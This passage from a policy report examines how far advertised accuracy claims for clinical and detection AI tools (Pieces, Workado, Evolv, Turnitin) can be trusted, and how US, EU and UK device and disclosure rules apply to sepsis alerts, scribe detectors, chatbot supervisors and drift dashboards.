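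But the maker also has a product to sell, and some of what matters is visible only at the hospital. The maker's test can't establish how common errors are in a particular clinic's notes, whether the alarms reach someone who has time to respond, or whether doctors have stopped reading unflagged sentences. A hospital could sensibly leave the large accuracy test to the maker and check these things itself, if it can see the maker's results. The 2026 questionnaire asks hospitals what share of their AI tools they have development and testing information for. A hospital that has no such information about a tool can't tell whether the maker did the accuracy test at all.

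## Legal and institutional challenges to accuracy claims

A hospital with no test results for a tool can only ask the seller for them or trust the advertising, but government authorities can demand the evidence behind an advertised figure. In the United States, the Texas attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, have challenged claims by three companies whose products were already in use: Pieces Technologies, Workado and Evolv. Several universities have also rejected Turnitin's detector of AI-written text without waiting for an authority to act. Only the Pieces case concerns AI that checks other AI, as the other products check people or their writing.

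### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment from their records. When the software passed a million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) put the software's "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% and said it guaranteed the low rate in its contracts. The company later advertised a rate below 1 in 100,000. In a million summaries, the first rate would mean fewer than 1,000 severe errors and the second fewer than 10.

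At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General. It is less clear whether the advertised rate persuaded them. In the 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land praised the software and pointed to how few edits clinicians made to its summaries. As with Abridge's notes, a low number of edits is weak evidence of accuracy. A case study on the American Hospital Association's website, Pieces Technologies' *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform* (2024), repeats this praise but attributes it to an unnamed "hospital leader". It gives success rates for predicting when patients will go home, but no error rate for the summaries.

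A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company checks for severe errors by selecting summaries at random and having an "adversarial" AI compare them with the medical record. The AI flags any summary that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviews and corrects the flagged summaries.

Random selection is a good start, but if physicians read only the summaries the AI flags, the measured error rate depends on how many errors the AI misses. Suppose 300,000 sampled summaries contain six severe errors, a rate of 1 in 50,000. If the AI flags only two and physicians confirm both, the company can report a rate of 1 in 150,000. Physicians would find the other four only by also reading summaries the AI had passed. By the rule of three, even a perfect checker would need to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support the advertised rate, and the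 spokesperson did not say how many were checked.

It also does not explain how bad an error must be to count as "severe". Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, the same as 1 in 100,000. A hospital could not tell from the names whether "severe" or "critical" errors were worse.

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that an investigation had found the rates "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces said the investigation had included an interview and extensive documents on its classification system, evidence and calculations. Paxton's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about its methods, and it published no corrected rate, so outsiders don't know how far off the rates may have been.

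Pieces and Texas signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which settled the dispute without a trial. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. If the company advertises an accuracy figure, it must disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated. An independent auditor is optional. Pieces must also tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. Pieces paid no penalty, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

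Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that Paxton's press release had implied the agreement mentions the safety of its products, when it does not. It also argued that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. This is a fair point, but the lack of a common system is also a good reason not to advertise a rate without defining it.

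The dispute did not drive all customers away. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that two health systems took part in a $25 million investment in the company about a week before the settlement. Seven months after the settlement, MetroHealth (2025), a health system in Ohio, announced that it would use Pieces in inpatient and outpatient care. Its announcement emphasises saving clinicians' time, though MetroHealth may have examined the evidence and been satisfied.

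### Workado

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a detector of AI-written text to marketers, students and other writers, who could use it to check whether their own work read like a chatbot's. From at least November 2022 until June 2024, the company's website advertised 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some places. In one advertisement, the company presented false alarms as a strength, saying the tool "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

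According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's 98.3% accuracy figure came from someone else's test, on a different kind of text from the marketing copy its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado said on its website that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, but it had neither trained the model nor tested it on marketing copy.

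The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado could have seen from these results that the 98.3% figure did not apply to its customers.

The FTC's publicity confused these two measures. When it announced the case in April 2025, the FTC gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text and called it no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the sensitivity. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the specificity follows from the accuracy:

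specificity = 2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

The model would then have wrongly flagged about 4% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half. That difference matters a great deal to a student accused of cheating. The complaint limits the coin-toss comparison to customers who only want to know whether their AI-written copy would be caught. Neither figure supports an advertised accuracy of 98%.

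The Workado case is better evidence that a company made an unsupported claim than that institutions relied on it. Workado sold unlimited use of its detector for $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024, but the complaint does not give the number of subscribers or name a school or employer that used the detector.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep the test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, and the counts of correct and incorrect results. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement, and the email said the company hoped they would use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

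Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already required adequate evidence. Customers may not get to see that evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis published for public comment, said that Workado would have to describe its evidence on its website whenever it made a claim. The final order refers to a provision on such public statements but does not contain one.

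### Evolv

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through security scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. In the complaint, quoted by Inside Global Tech, the FTC argues that the scanners detect only metal, so calling them something other than metal detectors is "solely a marketing distinction".

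The evidence the FTC made public came from use in schools, not a controlled test. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The FTC does not explain whether half of the students set off a false alarm or half of the alarms were false. In a school of 1,000 students, the first would mean 500 needless searches, while the second would mean 10 if the scanners stopped 20 students. Evolv later warned schools that a new setting meant to catch more knives would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

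NBC Chicago found stabbings at other schools with Evolv scanners, including one in Columbus, Ohio, two months after the district signed a $3 million contract. A district in Utica, New York, cancelled its contract after a stabbing in 2022. These incidents disprove the claim that the scanners detect all weapons, if the knives went through them. They don't show what share of weapons the scanners miss, because nobody knows how many students carried weapons through unnoticed.

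The settlement prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarms, costs or test results. It also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Baltimore's public schools did not qualify because they signed their four-year, $5.46 million deal in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology.

According to PYMNTS's *FTC*, Evolv replied that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" and said that the dispute was about marketing. The marketing could still have reduced safety, because a school that believed the scanners would detect all weapons might have cut back on other precautions.

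KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that some Utah schools had problems with Evolv's scanners, while others valued them as a deterrent. A scanner that misses many knives might well deter students from bringing knives, as long as they believe it works. But deterrence is a different benefit from the one Evolv advertised, and it would need its own evidence.

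### Turnitin and the universities

Many universities already paid Turnitin to check essays for plagiarism, and they began using its AI detector without having to choose it. According to Vanderbilt University's *Turnitin's New AI Writing Detection (and what it means for your teaching)* (2023), the detector appeared on 4 April 2023 in software that staff already used. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Settings* still describes the feature as "On by default". A purchasing committee that reviews only new products would not have discussed it.

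Turnitin claimed that its AI detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of human-written papers. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* acknowledges that Turnitin also warned users the tool would make mistakes. The company said it would rather miss some AI writing than accuse an innocent student.

Vanderbilt University tried Turnitin's AI detector for several months, met with the company and consulted other universities, then switched the detector off in August 2023. DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin's AI detection feature* recounts that Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% false alarm rate could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year. That is an upper estimate, since it assumes that students wrote every paper themselves and that the rate was a full 1%. In its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling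 Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed explanation of how the detector worked. The university did not see other companies' detectors as a solution, because it would have to give them students' work under unknown privacy policies.

The share of flagged students who are innocent also depends on how many papers chatbots write. Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If chatbots wrote 10% of the 75,000 papers, about one in ten flags would be wrong. If they wrote only 1%, more than half would be wrong. A university doesn't know how many of its students' papers chatbots wrote and can't easily find out afterwards, because a student often has no way to prove who wrote an essay.

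A university can test an AI-writing detector for false alarms by running it on essays that students submitted before chatbots were available. If the detector flagged none of 300 such essays, its false alarm rate would probably be below about 1%. The test would not measure how much AI writing the detector misses, and students may write differently now, but the university can do it with its own students' essays and without the vendor's help.

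Universities reached different decisions about AI detectors. Baylor University's *Turnitin AI Expiration* announced that Turnitin's AI detection feature would lapse at the end of 2023 because of "too much uncertainty", much of it about accuracy. Pike (2024), in *Comparing Notes*, wrote that Virginia Tech had decided not to provide detectors because they were unreliable and false alarms could have serious consequences. He added that many other universities provided them and tried to make sure staff understood the limitations.

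Temple University's *Turnitin AI Detector* (2025, last revised April 2026) lets teachers use the detector only if they request access and complete a short training course. Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* says that a flag should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Austin Peay State University's *Generative AI Resources* calls for a faculty-led review that includes a conversation with the student but, because the university has a contract for Turnitin, recommends it to teachers who want a detector.

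These rules should prevent some unfair punishments, but students still have to defend themselves when the detector flags them. The rules also depend on teachers treating a flag as a reason to look for evidence. A teacher who already believes the flag may take an anxious student's answers as an admission of guilt.

### Why consumer law acts late

Vanderbilt acted much faster than the authorities did.

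| Product | Starting point | Challenge | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Appeared at Vanderbilt, April 2023 | Vanderbilt switched it off, August 2023 | 4 months |
| Pieces | Announced a rate below 0.1%, August 2023 | Texas settlement, September 2024 | 13 months |
| Workado | Accuracy claims on its website by November 2022 | FTC complaint announced, April 2025 | 29 months |
| Evolv | Earliest contracts schools could cancel, April 2022 | FTC complaint, November 2024 | 31 months |

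Vanderbilt could switch off Turnitin's detector because it had doubts, without having to prove that Turnitin's figure was false. An authority has to learn of a claim, obtain the evidence and then negotiate or go to court, and by then customers may have used the product for years. When the FTC announced its case against Workado, the company's accuracy claims had been off its website for ten months.

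Authorities also depend on someone noticing a problem. A stabbing at a school with scanners attracts attention, but an invented detail in a patient's summary may not.

A company can violate consumer law by advertising a figure it has no good evidence for, even if the figure later turns out to be right. The FTC charged, for example, that Workado's claim was false or misleading "or was not substantiated at the time". This standard suits oversight tools because the FTC doesn't have to measure how much a tool misses, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

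The remedies are weaker, however. Workado paid no fine for its original claims, though each breach of the final order could cost it up to $53,088. In 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled that the law under which the FTC later sued Evolv does not allow it to recover customers' money. Even letting schools out of their contracts was disputed within the FTC. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2024) supported the case against Evolv but opposed that part of the settlement, while Commissioner Andrew Ferguson accepted it but called its legal basis "a closer question".

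None of the three settlements required the company to withdraw its product or improve it. A company can comply by dropping its accuracy figures and advertising something vaguer, such as time saved. That would stop a bad number from misleading customers, but they would know even less about the product.

The cases show that institutions came to depend on products whose makers had made doubtful claims, in ways that included multi-year contracts and a feature that was switched on by default. We can't infer from them how common such reliance is, because authorities choose which cases to pursue. Sellers who make vaguer claims may escape attention, because a promise of "high accuracy" is harder to challenge than a precise and extraordinary figure such as 1 in 100,000. All three companies settled, so no court weighed the evidence, and the public record consists largely of allegations and denials.

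A buyer can get some of the same protection much earlier through its contract. Before signing, a hospital could ask for the kind of records that the FTC ordered Workado to keep, including the test data and the full counts of correct and incorrect results. It could also reserve the right to cancel if the tool does worse on the hospital's own cases than it did in testing. Most of Evolv's school customers could not cancel their contracts until the FTC intervened.

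## Which oversight tools medical device law covers

Authorities applied consumer law to Pieces and Workado only after customers had been using their products. Medical device law can require a company to produce its evidence before the first sale, but only if the product legally counts as a device. In the United States, a sepsis alert counts as a device, but a detector that checks an AI scribe's notes probably doesn't. The FDA has said little about most other software that monitors AI.

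### The four criteria

The main test in US law is intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. A device's components and accessories also count as devices. The same language model could therefore be part of a device in one product but not in another.

In December 2016, Congress took several kinds of software out of this definition. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, list five: administrative support for health facilities, general wellness, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient). Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act excludes decision support only if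 it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
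4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails one of these criteria is a device only if it has a medical purpose. A payroll program fails the third criterion, but it isn't a device because it isn't intended to treat disease. The question of medical purpose therefore comes before the question of whether an exclusion applies.

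The maker normally answers both questions itself. A company that believes its product is exempt can sell it without asking the FDA, which may then never see the product or its test results.

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, contains the current interpretation of the criteria. This guidance replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, and the agency reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

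The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA held that exempt software must offer a list of options. It still considers that a single specific recommendation fails criterion 3, but it now says it will use enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the law, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes such software as potentially "non-device". The FDA's position is narrower, because the software still fails a criterion for exemption and the agency could reverse its choice not to enforce.

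The FDA applies the same policy to some risk scores. One example in the full guidance (FDA, 2026) is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it would leave alone a tool that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but would regulate one that predicts deaths in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate response.

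The difference is time, because the FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act urgently can't review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as a failure of criterion 3, but it now considers it under criterion 4. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single publication from 2004. The citation is fairly criticized, but in newer experiments, such as Jabbour and colleagues', clinicians followed bad advice even when they could see a basis for it.

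To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what data the software uses, how they developed and validated it, and the results of the clinical studies. The software should also alert the clinician when expected data are missing. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its users have time to think. The FDA still considers it a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove a recommendation.

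It would therefore be hard for an unvalidated tool to qualify for the exemption as written. But the FDA sets no minimum accuracy for exempt software, and since makers classify their own products, a buyer may be the only outsider who checks whether the disclosures exist. The agency also offers developers less help with the studies. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, although the version reissued three weeks later still refers readers to it.

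### Four tools under US law

| Tool | Is it a device? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Yes | Settled in FDA guidance |
| Detector of unsupported claims in an AI scribe | Probably not | Unaddressed |
| Model supervising a patient-facing medical chatbot | Probably, as part of a chatbot that gives medical advice | Arguable; unaddressed if sold alone |
| Hospital dashboard tracking an AI device's drift | Probably not, if it shows only overall performance | Arguable |

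A sepsis alert has a medical purpose, so its status depends on the exclusion. Under criterion 1, routine vital signs taken at separate moments generally don't form a pattern, but the FDA counts hourly pulse and oxygen readings as one. An alert that analyses those readings would therefore fail criterion 1. An alert that uses only lab results and occasional readings could meet the first two criteria. It would still fail the third, because an alarm is a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth, because it supports an urgent decision. The policy on single recommendations doesn't cover it, because that policy still requires software to meet criterion 4. The FDA names sepsis alarms as devices in its guidance, though the guidance is not binding.

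For a detector inside an AI scribe, the harder question is whether it has a medical purpose at all. It is meant to make a note match a conversation, and the maker can argue that this is record-keeping, not diagnosis. The FDA treats some patient summaries, such as discharge papers, as exempt, but the law firm Frier Levitt points out that the guidance does not directly address documentation assistants. The four criteria also fit the detector poorly. It doesn't meet criterion 3 because it makes no recommendation about treatment, but it needs that exclusion only if it has a medical purpose.

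The answer could change if the scribe also proposed a diagnosis. The closest FDA example is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation. This software falls under enforcement discretion if a clinician reviews and finalises the text. A detector that silently corrected such a draft, as Abridge's system can correct a note, would raise a question under criterion 4, because the clinician might not know what it had changed or why.

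Patient-facing chatbots are easier to classify in principle. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers, rather than professionals, meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is a program that helps people with diabetes calculate their insulin dose. A chatbot that tells a patient whether to take another tablet seems to meet the definition too, while one that only books appointments is administrative. Calls that remind patients of a doctor's instructions, or ask about symptoms and pass the answers to a nurse, fall between the two. Under separate policies, the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk patient software. Frier Levitt notes that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots, and a discussion paper the FDA published in August 2026 doesn't change the law.

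If the chatbot is a medical device, a model that supervises it is presumably part of that device. The supervising model exists to stop the chatbot from giving dangerous advice, so the maker would have to count it among the product's safety controls.

The drift dashboard shows a hospital whether an AI device is getting less accurate, for example because the hospital's patients have changed. It makes no recommendation about any individual patient, which is a good argument that it has no medical purpose. It might also fall under the exclusion for administrative software, which covers business analytics. But the exclusion for displaying device data does not cover software that interprets the data. The dashboard could also count as an accessory, which the FDA describes as something intended to support, supplement or augment the performance of another device, and a vendor might advertise it in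 those words. The case for calling it a device would be much stronger if it warned a doctor that the AI's result for a particular patient was probably wrong.

### Monitors sold alone and monitors inside a device

The same monitor can get very different scrutiny depending on how a company sells it. If it is built into a device, the maker has to include it in the risk analysis and show that it works as designed. For example, according to the summary of one cleared sepsis alert, documentation confirmed that "all risk controls are implemented and effective". This doesn't guarantee a separate test of the monitor, because a maker could submit results only for the system as a whole. Hippocratic AI's headline figures had the same problem.

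A company that sells a general-purpose monitor to chatbot developers may never deal with the FDA. The agency requires makers of finished devices to follow its quality rules but only encourages component makers to do so. The chatbot's maker would have to answer for the vendor's monitor, and would need the vendor's test results to do that.

A product can also combine device and non-device functions. The FDA then reviews the device function and can consider how the non-device functions affect it. If a hospital's record system contained both a sepsis alert and a scribe, the FDA could ask whether an error in a note might affect the alert, but it would not review the scribe's detector separately.

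### Sepsis tools with and without authorisation

The FDA has authorised at least two AI tools in its category for software that predicts or diagnoses sepsis. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes the first, Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis. The tool calculates a risk score from up to 22 items in the patient's record, but only once a clinician suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture.

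The second comes from Bayesian Health, a spin-off of Johns Hopkins University, where the TREWS alert originated. The FDA cleared its Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April 2026. It monitors adult patients continuously whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, so it is much closer to what hospitals usually mean by a sepsis alert. MedCity News (2026) called it the first cleared AI system of that kind.

That clearance came about eight years after Epic released its sepsis model. MedCity News reports that many AI sepsis tools have been used as general decision support without FDA review. The FDA had already excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption in September 2022, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*.

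The 2026 guidance sets no transition period or deadline for the older tools, and there appears to be no public record of the FDA ordering hospitals to switch them off. In August 2025, nearly three years after the earlier guidance, many hospitals were still using one of the two versions of Epic's model. Wide use of a sepsis alert therefore doesn't show that the FDA has reviewed it, but a hospital can check by looking the product up in the agency's public database.

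### What 510(k) clearance demands

Bayesian used the 510(k) route, by which most moderate-risk devices reach the US market. An applicant must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A company without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. Prenosis took that route, and its product then became the predicate for Bayesian's.

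ImmunoScore makes one prediction for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis, while Bayesian's tool uses 115 items from the record and keeps reassessing every patient. The FDA accepted that both help clinicians assess the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, and that testing had addressed the differences between them.

The FDA's clearance summary (2026) gives the results of a study of 7,732 stays at four hospitals. Software first ruled out stays with no sign of infection and organ failure, and physicians judged the rest. The physicians also reviewed some of the stays the software had ruled out, to check for verification bias, but the summary doesn't report how many they reviewed or what they found.

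| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis stays flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2–84.6% |
| Stays without sepsis left unflagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8–90.2% |
| Individual flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0–13.2% |

Bayesian's target was for the lower end of the interval to exceed 80% on each of the first two measures. It missed the target for sepsis stays, where the tool would have had to flag about 198 of the 233. The FDA cleared it anyway on the "totality of device performance", including the share of flags that were correct. The FDA allowed for the fact that only about 3% of these patients had sepsis, whereas ImmunoScore's patients were already under suspicion. That allowance is reasonable, but readers can't make the comparison because the summary doesn't give ImmunoScore's figure.

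The figures are also weaker evidence of early warning than they seem. A flag counted as correct if it appeared up to 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so a warning 20 hours after onset would count. The tool's inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, some of which may be there because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The summary gives no result for predictions made before treatment began, a check on which Epic's first model did badly. A 510(k) also doesn't generally require evidence that patients do better.

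Even so, the decision came almost 14 months after the FDA received the application on 6 March 2025, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The company may have needed some of that time to answer questions. Bayesian's founder, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News that the company had spent years working with the FDA on matters such as the definition of sepsis, missed cases and alert fatigue.

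### After the device is on sale

Once a device is cleared, its maker must register it, keep its labelling truthful and run a quality system. The maker must also review, approve and document every design change, and a significant change may need a new 510(k). These duties give cleared devices an advantage over AI scribes, whose buyers may not know when the product has changed.

Makers must also report to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must do the same for a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days.

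These rules are better suited to a broken pump than to an alert that misses patients. In its study, Bayesian's tool missed about one in five hospital stays with sepsis, so one more miss would not show that it had malfunctioned. If the software gave no alert, a nurse might not think of it as a possible cause of a patient's death. Reports of individual incidents could therefore stay rare even as the tool's sensitivity fell.

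Under its plan for monitoring the product after sale, Bayesian is to collect data on both stays and flags, investigate any decline and tell users how the device is performing. If the company carries out the plan well, hospitals will get information that incident reports can't provide. The summary gives no schedule and doesn't mention publishing the results, so a hospital considering a purchase may have to ask an existing customer for them.

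A device maker's own dashboard for monitoring drift gets some scrutiny under medical device law, because the quality rules require companies to validate software they use in their quality systems. A hospital that builds or buys a similar dashboard has no equivalent duty under that law.

### Disclosure rules for record systems

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, has required disclosure about many predictive tools whether or not they are devices. It applies to record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these, including who built and funded the tool,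 what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers have also had to apply risk management.

HTI-1 named specific information that a hospital's purchasing committee could ask for, though it did not require good results and let developers mark some of the information as unavailable. The rule clearly covered a sepsis alert supplied with the record system. It is less clear whether it covered a detector of unsupported claims, since that depended on whether the detector supported decision-making.

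These requirements are about to end. In December 2025, the ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all the AI disclosure requirements, often called "model cards", in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, known as HTI-5. The final rule was released on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it keeps the proposed cut to AI disclosure (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few amendments that follow on 1 January 2027, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

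ONC justified the proposed cut by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Clinical utility is a poor test of a model card. It may well be that few doctors open one while treating a patient, but its most likely reader is someone deciding whether to buy or switch on the tool. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it. From January, hospitals will have to get the same information through their contracts. Under criterion 4, the FDA will still recommend, but not require, that makers of exempt decision support disclose their validation results.

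### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The regulation has no equivalent of the four US criteria. Rule 11 sets the software's class according to the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in class I. An independent certification organisation, called a notified body, must assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold. For most class I software, the maker itself declares that the product complies.

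In the EU, a sepsis alert would be in class IIb or III. It would not be exempt even if a clinician could review its reasoning, though a less urgent tool might be exempt on that basis in the United States. Whether the scribe's detector is covered again depends on whether producing an accurate note is a medical purpose. The case for excluding the drift dashboard is clearer under EU guidance than under US law, because the EU test is whether software acts for the benefit of individual patients, and a chart of overall accuracy doesn't. The rules on accessories could still apply to a vendor. A chatbot that gives patients medical advice would probably be in class IIa at least, with its supervisor assessed as part of it.

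The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which would include a sepsis alert but not most class I software. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the changes are in force. The European Parliament's summary of the amended text gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws, which include the device rules.

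The AI Act comes closer than US device law to recognising monitors as a category, because it covers AI that serves as a "safety component" of a regulated product. A model that stops a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice seems to fit that description. However, the Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition, and device makers may have fewer duties under the Act than its original text suggested. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where other product laws give equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that a December 2025 European Commission proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

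Great Britain still classifies software under rules based on an older EU directive that lacks Rule 11, so makers can sell some diagnostic software in Great Britain on their own declaration, even though it would need a notified body's assessment in the EU. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said it intends to move such software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

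Britain has also been more direct than the FDA about AI scribes. NHS England's 2025 guidance says that a product that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is. A detector built into the second kind would then be part of a medical device, though possibly one in the lowest class, which doesn't require outside assessment. It is less clear whether drift monitors count as devices. In late 2024 the MHRA chose one, made by Newton's Tree, for a pilot scheme that explores how to regulate new kinds of medical AI.

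### Should device law cover more monitors?

Many developers think US law already covers too much decision support software. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), by the law firm Covington, recounts the complaint that the FDA's 2022 guidance made developers add artificial choices to software even when clinical guidelines pointed to one best option. Critics also argued that some of the FDA's conditions had no clear basis in the statute and held back useful products. These critics included the chair of the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

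The case for exempting monitors from review is even stronger when the system they check is itself exempt. If a company can sell an AI scribe without review but needs 14 months to get a detector for it cleared, it might well sell the scribe without the detector, and patients would be worse off. Review could also slow improvements, since a vendor may want to update a detector whenever the scribe's underlying model changes. A drift dashboard that misses half of all problems can still be better than no dashboard, provided the hospital keeps its other checks.

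That proviso is the weak point, because a hospital that believes its detector catches 97% of unsupported claims has a reason to let doctors read their notes less carefully. If it does, the detector affects patients even though it never recommends a treatment. Classifying monitors by whether they give medical advice misses this risk. Complaints and lost sales are also unlikely to expose a bad monitor.

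Bayesian's clearance is evidence for both sides. The review was slow, and the FDA cleared the tool even though it had missed its own target. But anyone can now read that it missed the target, how many sepsis stays it flagged and how few of its flags were correct. Abridge's web white paper gives no false alarm rate. Regulators could require makers of low-risk monitors to disclose results like Bayesian's without making them wait for clearance. HTI-1 took roughly this approach to predictive tools in record systems, but those requirements are about to be removed from US law.

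## Proposed standards of evidence

From the end of December 2026, makers of US hospital record software will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were validated. Several organisations have proposed other standards of evidence, some for regulators to enforce and some for hospitals or researchers to adopt voluntarily. The most detailed comes from the FDA and covers only generative AI products that count as medical devices. A detector inside an AI scribe probably doesn't count as one, but a hospital could still ask the vendor for the same evidence.

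### The FDA's risk grid

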